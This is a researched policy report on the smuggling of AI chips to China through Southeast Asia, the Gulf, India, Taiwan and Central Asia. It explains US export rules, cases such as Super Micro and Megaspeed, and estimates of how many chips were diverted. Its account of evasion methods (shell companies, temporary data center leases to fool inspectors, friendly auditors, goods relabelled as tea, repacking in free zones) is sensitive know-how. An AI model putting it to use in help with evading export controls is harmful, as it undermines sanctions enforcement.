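# Diversion of AI Chips through the Middle East, India, Taiwan and Central Asia

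## How US export rules follow a chip abroad

In export control, diversion means sending a controlled item to a user or country the rules do not allow, usually after a lawful first sale. For AI chips, the barred destination is nearly always China, but sometimes Russia. A company in a third country buys the chips openly, with ordinary-looking paperwork, and someone then ships them on. The United Arab Emirates (UAE) and its Gulf neighbours, India, Taiwan, and the states of Central Asia and the Caucasus have all come under suspicion as intermediaries, though the quality of the evidence varies widely.

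Whether a shipment breaks US law depends on a few definitions and country lists in the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover exports of civilian goods and of "dual-use" goods that also have military uses. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the EAR. BIS first imposed its controls on advanced chips in October 2022, added to them a year later in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls*, and has rewritten parts of them several times since.

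### The chips and the servers

An AI chip is a processor that does huge numbers of multiplications and additions at the same time, which is most of the work in training and running an AI model. The best-known examples are the H100 and H200 from Nvidia, a California company that designs its chips and has TSMC manufacture them in Taiwan. H100s are usually sold in servers that hold eight of them on one board, with fast links that let all eight work on a single job. Each server also contains ordinary processors, memory, network cards and extensive cooling. An AI data center connects hundreds or thousands of these servers on one network.

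AI servers are bulky, but commercial freight carries heavier goods every day. An eight-chip server weighs over a hundred kilograms, and GZERO Media (2026) describes some newer AI servers as the size of a refrigerator and several thousand pounds in weight. Nvidia's co-founder Jensen Huang used to argue that such machines were too big to smuggle. In August 2026, however, Taiwanese authorities charged several people over the alleged smuggling of 74 servers into China. The servers were worth roughly $40 million together, or about $540,000 each, so even a single container of them would be very valuable.

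### Why a chip made in Taiwan stays under US rules

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) claims authority over an H100 that is made in Taiwan, put into a server there and sold to a buyer in Dubai, even if it never enters the United States. Under BIS's *§ 734.9 Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules*, a foreign-made item is "subject to the EAR" (the Export Administration Regulations) if it is the direct product of certain US technology or software, or if it comes from a plant whose major equipment is itself such a product. Chip designers rely on US software and chip factories on US machines, so in practice an advanced AI chip meets the test wherever it is made. BIS gathered these rules into one section of the EAR in the Federal Register (2022). The rule for advanced computing chips applies worldwide. BIS kept that scope in November 2026 while scrapping most of the rule that had introduced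 it, which the law firm Morrison Foerster considered a major development in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

An item subject to the EAR can be sold legally, but the sale may need a license, which is BIS's permission for a named seller to send named goods to a named recipient. Whether a license is needed depends on what the item is, where it is going, what the recipient will do with it, and who the recipient is. AI chips come mainly under entry 3A090 of the EAR's control list, and computers that contain them under 4A090, so building a chip into a server does not take it out of the rules.

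The EAR distinguishes three kinds of movement. An export is a shipment out of the United States. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.14 Reexport* (2024) defines a re-export as a shipment of an item subject to the EAR "from one foreign country to another foreign country". A transfer (in-country) is a change of user or use inside one foreign country, such as a sale from one Dubai company to another. All three can require a license, and whoever makes the shipment must get it, American or not.

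The end user is the party that will use the item, as declared to the exporter. It may differ from the buyer, the freight company and the "ultimate consignee", which is the last party to receive the goods. The EAR defines each role separately. Much of the trouble with diversion arises because these parties can differ and the seller usually knows the end user only from a form.

Suppose a factory in Taiwan ships an eight-chip server to a distributor in India. The chips are subject to the EAR, so the factory has to check whether it needs a license. It doesn't, because India is on a friendly list, the distributor has no Chinese parent company and the declared use is a commercial data center. The distributor then sells the server to a buyer in Shenzhen. That sale is a re-export to China and needs a license, which BIS would almost certainly refuse. By selling without one, the distributor breaches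 the EAR, even though no American took part in either sale. The factory has done nothing wrong unless it knew, or had good reason to know, where the server was going.

### Country groups and the headquarters rule

BIS sorts destinations into country groups, which determine how the EAR treats each one. Group A lists partners, with the most favoured in A:5 and those with fewer privileges in A:6. Group D lists countries of concern under five headings, which are D:1 (national security), D:2 (nuclear), D:3 (chemical and biological), D:4 (missile technology) and D:5 (countries under a US arms embargo). A country can appear under several headings, and in both A and D. The table shows the groups for the relevant countries just before the 2026 changes, as listed in the Code of Federal Regulations (2024).

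| Country | Groups that matter for chips | Chip license needed because of the destination? |
|---|---|---|
| China | D:1, D:4, D:5 | Yes |
| Russia | D:1, D:4, D:5 | Yes |
| UAE | D:4 | Yes |
| Saudi Arabia, Qatar, Kuwait, Bahrain, Oman | D:4 | Yes |
| Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Uzbekistan, Tajikistan, Turkmenistan, Armenia, Azerbaijan, Georgia | D:1 | Yes |
| India | A:5 | No |
| Taiwan | A:6 | No |

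The right-hand column follows the formula BIS described in July 2026 in the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026). BIS required a license for the advanced chips to any destination in D:1, D:4 or D:5, unless the country was also in A:5 or A:6. Israel, for example, is in D:4 but was exempt because it is also in A:6. Taiwan's D:3 entry has no bearing on chips.

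The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, a Biden-era scheme for rationing chips by country, added a worldwide license requirement to the EAR. BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the scheme, but it left the text in place until November 2026. For those eighteen months, the written regulation was stricter than the law as applied.

These lists are old, and BIS did not draw them up with AI in mind. The Gulf states are in D:4 because of missile technology. They came under the chip controls in October 2023, when BIS used the existing groups to extend its license requirement beyond the arms-embargoed countries. The groups are therefore a poor guide to where chips are diverted. In July 2026, BIS moved the UAE to A:5 but kept the chip license requirement for all but listed recipients. In November, it added five countries that the old formula did not cover.

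Under the headquarters rule, BIS requires a license for sales to any entity whose head office, or whose ultimate parent's head office, is in a D:5 country or Macau, wherever the chips are going. (Macau is listed separately because it is in D:1 and D:4 but not D:5. Hong Kong counts as part of China.) Without this rule, a Chinese company could easily avoid the destination test by buying through a subsidiary in Singapore. So the Indian subsidiary of a Chinese firm needs a license to buy H100s for a data center in Mumbai, although an Indian firm does not.

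The headquarters rule covers delivery of chips. As the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) applied it, the rule did not clearly stop a Chinese company from renting time on chips that somebody else owned abroad. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November 2026, targets large rentals of that kind and describes the new control as "a logical extension of existing controls". Renting is not diversion, because the chips stay where the license or the rules allow them to be, but a Chinese developer who can rent abroad has less reason to pay smugglers.

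### Total processing performance

BIS needs a number to decide which chips are powerful enough to control, and the main one is total processing performance (TPP). The definition is in a technical note to entry 3A090:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length, added up over all the processing units on the chip.

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations (multiply two numbers, add a third), in trillions per second. Bit length is the number of bits used to represent each number. The formula doubles MacTOPS because manufacturers normally count the multiplication and the addition as two operations. Multiplying by bit length puts different kinds of arithmetic on one scale, since a chip processes short numbers faster than long ones.

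The H100 has a TPP of about 15,800. Nvidia's data sheet lists about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which is 495 trillion multiply-accumulates, and 2 × 495 × 16 is about 15,800. The result is the same for 8-bit numbers, which the chip processes twice as fast. An eight-chip server therefore has a TPP of roughly 127,000. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites a TechCrunch calculation that roughly matches the per-chip figure, in which 12 million TPP equals about 750 H100 or H200 chips, or 16,000 each.

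TPP does not account for memory. An H200 has the same TPP as an H100, but it has more and faster memory, which makes it better for many AI tasks. BIS took this into account when it decided what China could buy.

### What China can buy lawfully

Until the end of 2025, the US allowed almost no sales of chips in this class to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) reviewed license applications under a "presumption of denial", meaning that it refused them unless the applicant could persuade it otherwise. On 8 December 2025, President Trump announced that he would allow sales of the H200 and similar chips to China. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect on 15 January 2026 by moving such chips to case-by-case review.

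To qualify, a chip must have a TPP below 21,000, have a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second, and already be on sale in the United States. The H200 is well under both limits. AMD's MI325X, the other example BIS names, is just under the TPP limit, which is presumably why BIS set the limit there. The B200, from Nvidia's next generation, is well above both limits.

The exporter must certify that sales to China will not delay any American order or take factory capacity away from chips for American users. The total TPP of a product sent to China and Macau may not exceed half of what US customers have received of the same product. The Chinese recipient must describe its security and its checks on customers, and no military user may have access, even remotely. An independent laboratory in the United States must also test a sample from every shipment, so a chip made in Taiwan has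 to travel to America and back across the Pacific. According to *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy* (2026), an article in *The Computer & Internet Lawyer*, it would presumably incur a 25 percent tariff on entry, which is how the US government takes its share of the sale.

The policy applies only to "exports from the United States", the wording that matters most for diversion. BIS kept the presumption of denial for re-exports from third countries, even of the same H200, and for sales to Chinese-headquartered companies outside China. An H200 shipped to Alibaba from a US testing laboratory with a license is therefore lawful, while an identical one shipped from a warehouse in Dubai without a license is contraband. The policy does not relax the rules for Russia.

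BIS approved the sale of 879,868 Nvidia and AMD chips to China, out of 3.4 million that the companies had asked to sell, according to licensing records for December 2025 to May 2026. The House Foreign Affairs Committee published the records on 19 November 2026, and CNA's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026) and other outlets reported them. Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* (2026) reports that 150,000 were approved for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD. All four are on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military companies, and together they account for about 31 percent of the approved chips.

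The 879,868 figure counts chips approved for export, not chips delivered to China. The orders Mathur (2026) reviewed in *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China* were marked "not shipped". Reuters reported in May that no H200 had yet arrived, a Commerce official told the committee in July that shipments had begun but were very few, and Nvidia says it has since stopped them.

The rules still bar every chip above the two limits, every sale to a military user, and every shipment that does not start in the United States. Demand for diverted chips exists because the most capable chips are all barred and few of the permitted ones have shipped. The gap between 3.4 million and 879,868 gives a rough idea of the scale of that demand but does not measure it, because sellers may well apply for more than they expect to sell. Chinese law does not restrain the trade either. Local vendors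 can sell restricted chips freely once they arrive, and GZERO Media notes that public records show Chinese universities and research institutes acquiring them through 2025 and 2026.

### Three grades of evidence

Claims about diversion vary widely in how strong their evidence is, but people tend to repeat them all with the same confidence. It helps to sort them into three grades.

A claim is **established** when a court has convicted someone, a defendant has pleaded guilty, or an agency has made a formal finding, for instance in a penalty order. The facts a defendant admits in a plea are about the most reliable available on this subject. An entry on the Entity List, BIS's blacklist of foreign parties, is also a formal finding, but a weaker one. It establishes only that the US government judged a company to be a risk, and the company gets no trial first.

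A claim is **alleged** when prosecutors have brought charges but there is no verdict yet, or when journalists or researchers have published documents such as invoices, customs records or company filings. Examples include the Taiwanese case of the 74 servers and the US case against employees of the American server maker Super Micro, whom the Justice Department accuses of routing $510 million worth of Nvidia-powered servers to China through Taiwan and Southeast Asia. The vivid details of the Super Micro case, such as dummy servers to fool inspectors and a hairdryer to remove labels, are also accusations. Allegations can still be strong evidence, and a customs record that lists the sender, the goods and the destination may be more informative than a vague official statement.

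A claim is **inferred** when it rests on an estimate. An analyst may compare the servers a country imported with the data centers known to exist there, or work back from the chips Chinese companies seem to be using to the number that must have entered China unlawfully. The total can only be estimated, since GZERO Media counts only about six US smuggling cases, and those include only schemes that were caught. But an import surplus can have innocent explanations, such as warehousing, lawful resale or unannounced data centers, and an estimate of the total doesn't show which country a given chip passed through.

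## Resellers and declared end users in third countries

Diversion often involves more than one middleman. A server maker or distributor sells to a reseller, the reseller sells to a company that calls itself the end user, and a freight firm delivers the servers to an address in that company's country. Someone then resells them to China. Almost every step involves a document or check, but most of these depend on the buyer being honest.

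In 2024, a company in eastern China reportedly ordered about 2,400 H100s, worth $120 million, from a broker in Malaysia. The broker helped it set up a Malaysian shell company with a website and an email address, and rented space in a Malaysian data center in case Nvidia staff came to look. After some weeks the chips left for China. The news site The Information pieced this account together from procurement documents and interviews with smugglers, distributors and Nvidia employees. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025), a paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, retells it. No court has tested the account, so it remains an allegation.

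### From the sale to the declared end user

Nvidia typically sells its AI chips to partners such as Dell and Super Micro, which build them into servers. The partners sell the servers to cloud companies and AI labs, sometimes through several layers of distributors and resellers. Nvidia, the server maker and the buyer often negotiate large orders together, but the server maker may know only the distributor on a small order.

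The documents at this stage are the purchase order and the buyer's statement of who will use the servers and for what. BIS does not review them before a sale that needs no license. It relies on exporters to screen their customers and report anything suspicious, and has few staff to do more. Grunewald and Fist counted six export control officers for all of East, South and Southeast Asia.

Exporters have limited reason to investigate who ends up with their chips. Breaking the rules is a crime only if done willfully, and although BIS can fine a company for a violation it did not know about, it is reportedly reluctant to. Grunewald and Fist conclude that the rules give sellers an incentive to know as little as possible. Nvidia has replied that illicit trade is a burden on its business, and a spokesperson quoted in Bloomberg's *US learnt to suspect Nvidia chips were smuggled to Alibaba via Thailand*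 (2026) said the company's diligence had led to prosecutions. Nvidia may have helped catch some smugglers and still have little reason to look for others.

Some sellers are deceived. In a case that ended in a guilty plea, a man named Hsu agreed to buy more than 7,000 H100 and H200 chips from the computer maker Lenovo for about $160 million through a company called Hao Global. Lenovo told The Wire China that this was a standard sale inside the United States and that the customer had falsified its identity, paperwork and compliance assurances. The court documents contain no indication that Lenovo took part.

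Resellers make diversion harder to trace, because each one knows its own customer but has to trust what that customer says about the next buyer. Grunewald and Fist think most smuggling happens among resellers, after distributors have sold the chips. If so, audits of distributors and contracts that forbid resale will stop only part of it.

The declared end user is the cheapest part of a chip order to fake. Smugglers can set up a shell company online in hours or days for a few thousand dollars, while investigators may need years to uncover it. Larger orders need a more convincing front, such as a real cloud company with physical premises. Fortune (2026) reported that prosecutors in the Super Micro case allege the defendants had a Southeast Asian company place orders as though the servers were for its own operations.

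### Delivery, re-export and arrival

A seller with doubts can send someone to inspect the servers, but the inspection only shows where they were that day. This is why the Malaysian broker needed to rent space for only a few weeks. The inspector may not be independent either. According to Nonproarchive's *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), prosecutors allege in the indictment that a defendant arranged for a "friendly" auditor and helped produce false leases.

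Sending the servers on to China requires a US license, but someone who has already lied about the end user won't apply for one. The remaining check is the customs declaration filed with the third country, and Chinese sellers have told reporters that they relabel shipments as tea or toys. Free zones make this easier because traders can repack goods there without bringing them into the domestic market. Local prosecutors may also have to find a crime under local law to charge. In early 2025, Singapore charged three people with fraud for allegedly misrepresenting the final destination of $390 million worth of servers that had gone to Malaysia.

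Traders told the Financial Times that many shipments then go to Hong Kong and over the border to Shenzhen. Once the chips are in China, buyers and sellers are often open about them. Costello (2026), writing for the business-data company WireScreen, examined more than 3,800 Chinese military and government procurement records and identified 374 companies buying or supplying Nvidia's AI chips. Many of the notices named the Nvidia products. Grunewald and Fist found 132 online listings for restricted servers and cards on three Chinese platforms, though some were probably fake. Arrival in China is therefore the best-documented part of the chain, but Chinese tenders and advertisements seldom show the route the chips took.

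### Why go through a third country

The main attraction is that the first sale may need no license. In 2024 and 2025, a buyer in Bangkok without a Chinese parent could order as freely as one in India or Taiwan. Bloomberg reports that Washington planned or considered controls on chip shipments to Thailand three times and never went ahead. A front company in the Gulf or Central Asia has to get past both BIS and the seller, or buy from a trader in a country with looser rules. The November 2026 rule is already affecting the trade. Thailand Business News' *Washington Chip Curbs Freeze Global Server Shipments and Test Thailand's Data Center* (2026) reported in December that Nvidia had told its server suppliers to halt shipments while it adapted to tighter US rules.

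A growing legitimate market also helps hide diversion, because an order for fifty servers from an unfamiliar company does not look unusual. Grunewald and Fist identified between five and ten mid-sized local cloud companies in each of Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand and Vietnam. Small integrators, which assemble and install servers for other firms, buy the same equipment.

Every extra company takes a cut, so Chinese buyers pay well above the maker's price. The evidence is patchy, and most of it dates from 2024. *Diversion and resale* (2026), a smuggling study by the research institute Epoch AI, suggests that resale prices may run 1.5 to 2 times the maker's price. It lists an order of about 2,000 chips, reported in August 2024, that sold for $103 million, or about $51,500 each, when the maker would have charged roughly $25,000 each. In another 2024 case, 4,800 chips worth $180 million sold for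 $230 million, a markup of only 28 percent. The 2,400 H100s that went through Malaysia work out at $50,000 each, while Hsu's price from Lenovo was under $23,000.

Epoch AI converts a Financial Times report of $1 billion in chips smuggled between April and July 2025 into about 24,000 chips. That is about $42,000 per chip, but Epoch AI presumably assumed a price to get the count, so the figure isn't independent evidence of the price. In July 2026, *Supermicro smuggling probes reportedly push Nvidia to tighten AI server checks further* (Chen, 2026) described Chinese buyers as willing to pay almost any price, but gave no figure.

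Grunewald and Fist, by contrast, concluded from the 2024 reports that smuggled chips were not substantially more expensive than chips bought legally in the United States. They cite a September 2024 Financial Times headline that Nvidia's chips were cheaper to rent in China than in the US. Yet they also estimate that three smuggling cases made a combined profit of about $140 million. Both could be true if American buyers were also paying resellers well above the maker's price during the shortage, but that is a guess. Even a modest markup is enough to cover a smuggler's expenses, since the 28 percent markup on the 4,800-chip order left $50 million for brokers, freight and a shell company.

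### Checking the power

Sellers and investigators can check whether a buyer has enough electricity to run the servers it orders. An eight-chip H100 server draws about 10 kilowatts at full load (Nvidia specifies a maximum of 10.2 kilowatts for its own version). Cooling and other equipment in the building might add 30 percent, for a total of 13 kilowatts. A buyer who orders 100 servers, or 800 chips, therefore needs about 1.3 megawatts of data center capacity, owned or rented. A buyer with a tenth of that capacity could run only about 10 of the servers, which is a reason to ask where the other 90 are going.

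The Super Micro indictment describes sales of about $2.5 billion worth of servers to a Southeast Asian buyer, which prosecutors call "Company-1", and alleges that the buyer could not store or use the quantities it was ordering. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that Company-1 is OBON, a company in Bangkok. In May 2024, OBON announced that it would put Nvidia servers in a small data center in the city.

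Epoch AI estimates that $2.5 billion bought about 80,000 chips, or 10,000 eight-chip servers. At 13 kilowatts each, the servers would need 130 megawatts, and somewhat more in practice, because Epoch AI assumes that half were newer B200s, which use more power. Bloomberg does not give the capacity of the Bangkok site, but if it was 5 megawatts, a generous assumption for a data center described as small, it could hold fewer than 400 of the servers. Company-1 also brought Super Micro nearly $100 million in revenue in the quarter ending in June 2024. At $200,000 to $250,000 per server, that is 400 to 500 servers, enough to fill a 5-megawatt site.

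Super Micro audited Company-1 and paused shipments to it in October 2024, then briefly held them again in April 2025. After a third review in August 2025, BIS asked for a hold on all shipments to Company-1, and the hold was still in force when prosecutors brought charges in March 2026. Prosecutors allege that most of the servers had gone to China by then. All three defendants have pleaded not guilty. US authorities have not publicly accused OBON of anything, and Bloomberg could not reach the company. Bloomberg's sources also said some of the servers went to Alibaba, which denies any involvement.

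A power mismatch, like an import surplus, can have an innocent explanation, such as rented space in other companies' data centers. A false lease can also hide a real mismatch, so it helps to check electricity bills as well as contracts. Grunewald and Fist mention other warning signs in a supposed cloud company, such as few maintenance requests and few customers.

The check also does little to catch small orders. *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled* (Gerut, 2026) describes a Florida front company that moved 400 A100s, an older Nvidia chip, through Thailand and Malaysia before the authorities stopped two further attempts. That many chips would fill fifty servers and need a few hundred kilowatts, which almost any commercial data center can supply.

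### Counting what the records show

The most careful count based on documents is by C4ADS (2026), a Washington nonprofit that investigates illicit networks using public records. It found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips in trade data that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. The shipments were worth about $13.4 million in total, or $268,000 each on average, which is roughly the price of one eight-chip server. At $25,000 to $50,000 a chip, that would be about 270 to 540 chips.

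In *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* (2026), C4ADS also searched Chinese government procurement contracts from 1 July 2025 to 15 January 2026 and found that universities and research institutions had bought at least 56 restricted chips for 11.9 million renminbi ($1.7 million). The chips were often buried in large orders covering many products, and the sellers were often regional resellers with no established license to sell Nvidia products. In one contract, a state-owned telecommunications institute bought four A100s for a "refined communications management platform" from a supplier that was not an authorized Nvidia distributor.

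C4ADS says its findings almost certainly understate the problem. It counted only chips named in a document, so it missed any that traders declared as something else, such as tea. The 50 shipments it found are therefore biased toward careless or unworried smugglers. Its procurement search covered only about six months and missed private companies, which are likely to be the biggest buyers. Nothing links the 56 chips in Chinese institutions to the 50 shipments or to any intermediary country.

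Other searches of this kind have also produced small totals. AEOW/INPACT (2025), a group of open-source investigators, found six shipments of A100s and H100s, together worth $642,060, to two Chinese companies through Vietnam and Malaysia.

### Estimating the rest

Grunewald and Fist tried to estimate how many AI chips were diverted to China in 2024, including undetected cases. They modeled two pathways. In one, many small vendors sell restricted chips in China, and the total is the number of vendors times each vendor's annual sales. From reporters' counts and their own searches, they estimated that there were 38 to 150 vendors. They put annual sales at 204 to 12,000 chips per vendor. The geometric means of these ranges are about 75 vendors and 1,600 chips, which gives about 120,000 chips a year. In the other pathway, one to ten cloud companies act as fronts, each buying 10,000 to 100,000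 chips and diverting 40 to 99 percent of them.

The model gives a 75 percent chance that only the vendor pathway was operating, a 20 percent chance that both were, and a 5 percent chance that the framework is wrong. Its median is about 140,000 chips, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Much of the estimate depends on large orders. Grunewald and Fist note that the press reports suggest average sales of only about 200 chips per vendor per year, which would total 15,000 chips for 75 vendors. They assume higher sales because some single orders ran to thousands of chips and because reporters may have missed the biggest smugglers. Both reasons are sensible, but they raise the estimate roughly eightfold.

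Epoch AI makes two estimates for the years to the end of 2025, both in H100-equivalents, a unit in which a more powerful chip counts as more than one H100. For the first, it adds up the publicly alleged cases, which come to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents, discounts them for false or exaggerated claims, and scales up for undetected cases. This gives a median of about 530,000. For the second, it adapts Grunewald and Fist's vendor model and gets a median of about 700,000. Blending the two gives a median of 660,000, with a 90 percent interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. That median would be about a third of all the AI computing power in China.

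The case-based estimate depends most on the detection rate, which nobody knows. Epoch AI's median is 25 percent, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. Its range is 10 to 80 percent in the main text but 10 to 60 percent in a note. If 100,000 diverted H100-equivalents have come to light, the true total is 400,000 at a 25 percent detection rate, a million at 10 percent and 125,000 at 80 percent.

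The list of cases is also dominated by two companies. Company-1 accounts for about 141,000 of the alleged H100-equivalents and Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, for about 111,000, together nearly nine-tenths of the total. Megaspeed is on the list because it had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips and Nvidia could account for only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. C4ADS has traced possible Chinese ties among Megaspeed's owners. But the missing chips did not necessarily go to China, and Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none did.

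The studies' estimates differ mainly because they measure different things. C4ADS counts chips named in records, a few hundred in total. Grunewald and Fist estimate the number of chips smuggled in one year. Epoch AI estimates all smuggling over a longer period that included far more B200s, and its unit gives those chips more weight. For 2024 alone, Epoch AI's figure is 169,000 chips, close to Grunewald and Fist's 140,000. Epoch AI borrowed part of Grunewald and Fist's model and relied on much of the same press reporting, so this agreement is weaker support than it would be if the estimates were independent.

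None of this yields a reliable share for each intermediary country. The vendor models start from sales inside China, where the route the chips took is no longer visible. The case lists depend on where prosecutors and reporters have looked, and two large Southeast Asian cases dominate them. Sales figures don't help much either, because Nvidia records revenue by where it bills the customer. Grunewald and Fist point out that Singapore accounted for 18 percent of Nvidia's revenue in 2024, but many customers are billed there for hardware delivered elsewhere. A single chip may also pass through several places. The Super Micro servers allegedly went through both Taiwan and Southeast Asia, and it isn't obvious which of the two to count them under.

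These numbers barely cover the Gulf, Central Asia and the Caucasus, partly because of how the studies were designed. C4ADS used Southeast Asian trade data, and the cloud companies in Grunewald and Fist's model are in Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand and Vietnam. All three studies count only chips bound for China, so their totals exclude servers that went through India to Russia.

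## UAE free zones and Dubai's re-export trade

Dubai is the UAE's main commercial port, and much of what arrives there is soon re-exported. Buyers in Iran have long used the city to get goods they can't order directly, and Russian buyers have done the same since 2022. Some AI chips may well reach China this way, but there is very little public evidence of it, much less than there is for ordinary goods.

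### How the Jebel Ali free zone works

Traders can repack goods in a UAE free zone outside the domestic market. A free zone also has its own company rules, which differ from those on the UAE "mainland", according to the UAE government's *Running a business in a free zone*. The Ruler of Dubai created the Jebel Ali Free Zone, beside the city's container port, by ordinance in 1980. Jafza, the authority that runs it, says it is the largest free zone in the world and has more than 11,000 companies.

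A foreigner can own a Jebel Ali company outright. Jafza's *Investor Guide* lists several legal forms, including a branch of an existing company and a "free zone establishment" with a single shareholder, either a person or another company. Most businesses want full ownership for ordinary reasons. Under the US headquarters rule, however, a Jebel Ali branch of a Shenzhen company counts as a Chinese buyer of AI chips. If the only shareholder is a private individual, the registration shows no Chinese parent, and the seller has to find out some other way who is paying.

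Jafza (2018) advertises zero import and re-export duties and no restrictions on taking capital out of the country. A trader can therefore fly in a pallet of servers, store it in a rented warehouse, split it into smaller lots and send them to several countries without paying UAE duty.

Free zones exempt goods from duty but not from US or UAE export controls. According to the US International Trade Administration's *United Arab Emirates Country Commercial Guide*, a handbook for exporters, the UAE requires the same permits for controlled goods in the free zones as elsewhere in the country.

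### What each authority can see

Four offices each have different, partial information about a shipment through Jebel Ali. Jafza knows who registered a company, what business it is supposed to do and which premises it rents. It also requires inspections, but its "fitness" certificates cover environment, health and safety, not whether the servers in a warehouse match an invoice.

Dubai Customs, an agency of the emirate, handles each consignment's declaration, which lists the sender, recipient, contents and value. It learns the actual contents only if someone opens the box. A federal body, the Executive Office for Control and Non-Proliferation (EOCN), reviews applications for permits to trade in controlled goods. Traders who mislabel goods or believe they aren't controlled don't apply for these permits.

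The US export control officer, a Commerce Department official posted abroad to check on buyers, starts from American paperwork such as license applications and the filings exporters make when goods leave the United States. A server shipped straight from a Taiwanese factory to Dubai produces no export filing, and neither does a resale inside the free zone. The officer can still ask to see the server if its first sale was licensed, because the officer then knows where it should be. If the seller skipped the license, the officer depends on a tip or help from Emirati officials.

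Free zones are harder to police than ordinary ports, mainly because goods change owner, packaging and destination there tax-free, so nobody has a financial reason to check them closely. Analysts cited by Israel Hayom (2026) also describe trade oversight in the UAE's free zones as less effective.

### The size of the re-export trade

The UAE re-exported AED 830.2 billion ($226 billion) of goods in 2025, 15.7 percent more than in 2024, according to Dubai Protocol's *UAE's non-oil foreign trade surpasses AED3.8 trillion for first time* (2026). Re-exports were a little over a fifth of the country's non-oil trade. Mobile phones and computers were among the leading imports, but the government did not say how much of the re-export total they made up.

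The nearest official figure for electronics comes from another group of Dubai free zones, run by the Dubai Integrated Economic Zones Authority (DIEZ). The Dubai Media Office's *DIEZ records highest non-oil trade performance in 2025* puts their non-oil trade at AED 491 billion ($134 billion), up 46 percent in a year. Machinery, electrical equipment and electronics made up over 70 percent of this, or at least $94 billion. China was the largest partner, with 28.7 percent of the total. These figures cover all non-oil trade, not just re-exports, so a phone imported from Shenzhen and re-exported to Nairobi may be counted twice. The category also includes many goods that are not electronics.

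More recent figures also cover only total trade. In the first half of 2026, the UAE's trade in telecoms goods came to AED 189.7 billion (about $52 billion), second only to gold, according to the Dubai Media Office's *UAE non-oil foreign trade approaches AED2 Trillion in H1 2026*.

AI servers would barely show up in the UAE's trade totals. A thousand eight-chip servers at $250,000 each would cost $250 million, about 0.1 percent of the UAE's annual re-exports and 0.3 percent of the machinery and electronics trade in the DIEZ zones. The DIEZ trade can grow by more than $250 million in a week. A smuggler could therefore hide servers in Dubai's trade, but the trade totals are not evidence that anyone has.

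### Iran

Companies in Dubai have long re-exported goods to Iran. *What is the Jebel Ali Free Zone?*, an older profile by the Wisconsin Project, an American group that tracks weapons proliferation, describes most companies in the zone as set up to re-export, with Iran and India as their largest markets.

*Preventing Iran's Military Reconstitution*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) after the US and Israeli strikes on Iran in 2026, identifies the UAE as the top source of Iranian imports in recent years. In 2024, 95 percent of the UAE's direct non-oil exports to Iran were re-exports. The trade data cover all non-oil goods and do not show where they originated, so they do not measure smuggling.

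The UAE and the United States also disagree about what counts as smuggling. The US embargo on Iran covers nearly all commercial goods and still applies after an item has been exported to another country. CSIS reports that Emirati authorities respect UN sanctions but usually decline to enforce sanctions that only the US or the EU has imposed. Dubai's officials may therefore let an American-made part go to Iran even though the shipment breaks US law.

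CSIS's most specific figures are for marine compression-ignition engines. Iran's imports of these engines rose by about 500 percent between 2021 and 2025, and almost all of them came from the UAE. The UAE imports such engines from the EU and Japan, so CSIS suspects that Emirati firms are re-exporting them to Iran. This is an inference from trade data, though a fairly strong one.

The clearest example for electronics comes from the Financial Times. *Iran's Guards Used UAE Company to Buy Military Satellite Equipment* (Johnson, Cook and Sevastopulo, 2026) reports that the aerospace force of Iran's Revolutionary Guards bought a motorized satellite antenna and accessories, about 1.8 tons in all, through an Emirati company called Telesun. A Chinese container ship took the goods from Shanghai to Dubai in August 2025. An Iranian vessel then carried them to Bandar Abbas, Iran, while its transponder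 falsely showed it in the Gulf of Oman. The Iranian recipient worked for a company that the United States had sanctioned in 2023 as a front for the Guards.

The allegation is well documented with satellite images and ship-location data, as Israel Hayom notes. But the case is limited as evidence about US-controlled goods. The antenna was made in China, so US export rules may not have applied to it. The shipment also did not depend on a Jebel Ali company, because Telesun is in Ras al-Khaimah, a different emirate, and the container only had to change ships at Jebel Ali port.

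The war may have damaged this trade more than sanctions did. Iran launched over 2,800 missiles and drones at the UAE between February and May 2026, and the UAE closed its embassy in Tehran. CSIS expects Iran to look for other routes, such as those through Pakistan and across the Caspian Sea. The UAE has not announced any change in its trade policy toward Iran, so a shift to other routes is still a forecast.

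### Russia

After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the UAE declined to impose sanctions and attracted a lot of Russian money and business. A Bloomberg report published in the trade journal AJOT in September 2023 described US and EU efforts to persuade countries like the UAE to withhold about 45 categories of "high-priority battlefield items", parts Russia uses in missiles, drones and helicopters. Emirati officials were considering export licenses for such goods, including chips, according to the South China Morning Post's *UAE mulls export controls on items sanctioned by US, EU*.

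In November 2023, the US Treasury acted against sanctions evasion in the UAE, Turkey and China and said that companies in all three were still sending high-priority goods to Russia, according to a Reuters report in the Milli Chronicle. About a week later, the European Commission told EU governments that the UAE had agreed to restrict re-exports of sensitive goods to Russia. *UAE agrees to curb key re-exports to Russia* (2023), by the Azerbaijani news agency Report, also quotes an Emirati official as saying that the country restricts exports of "identified dual-use products to conflict zones" and monitors them continuously.

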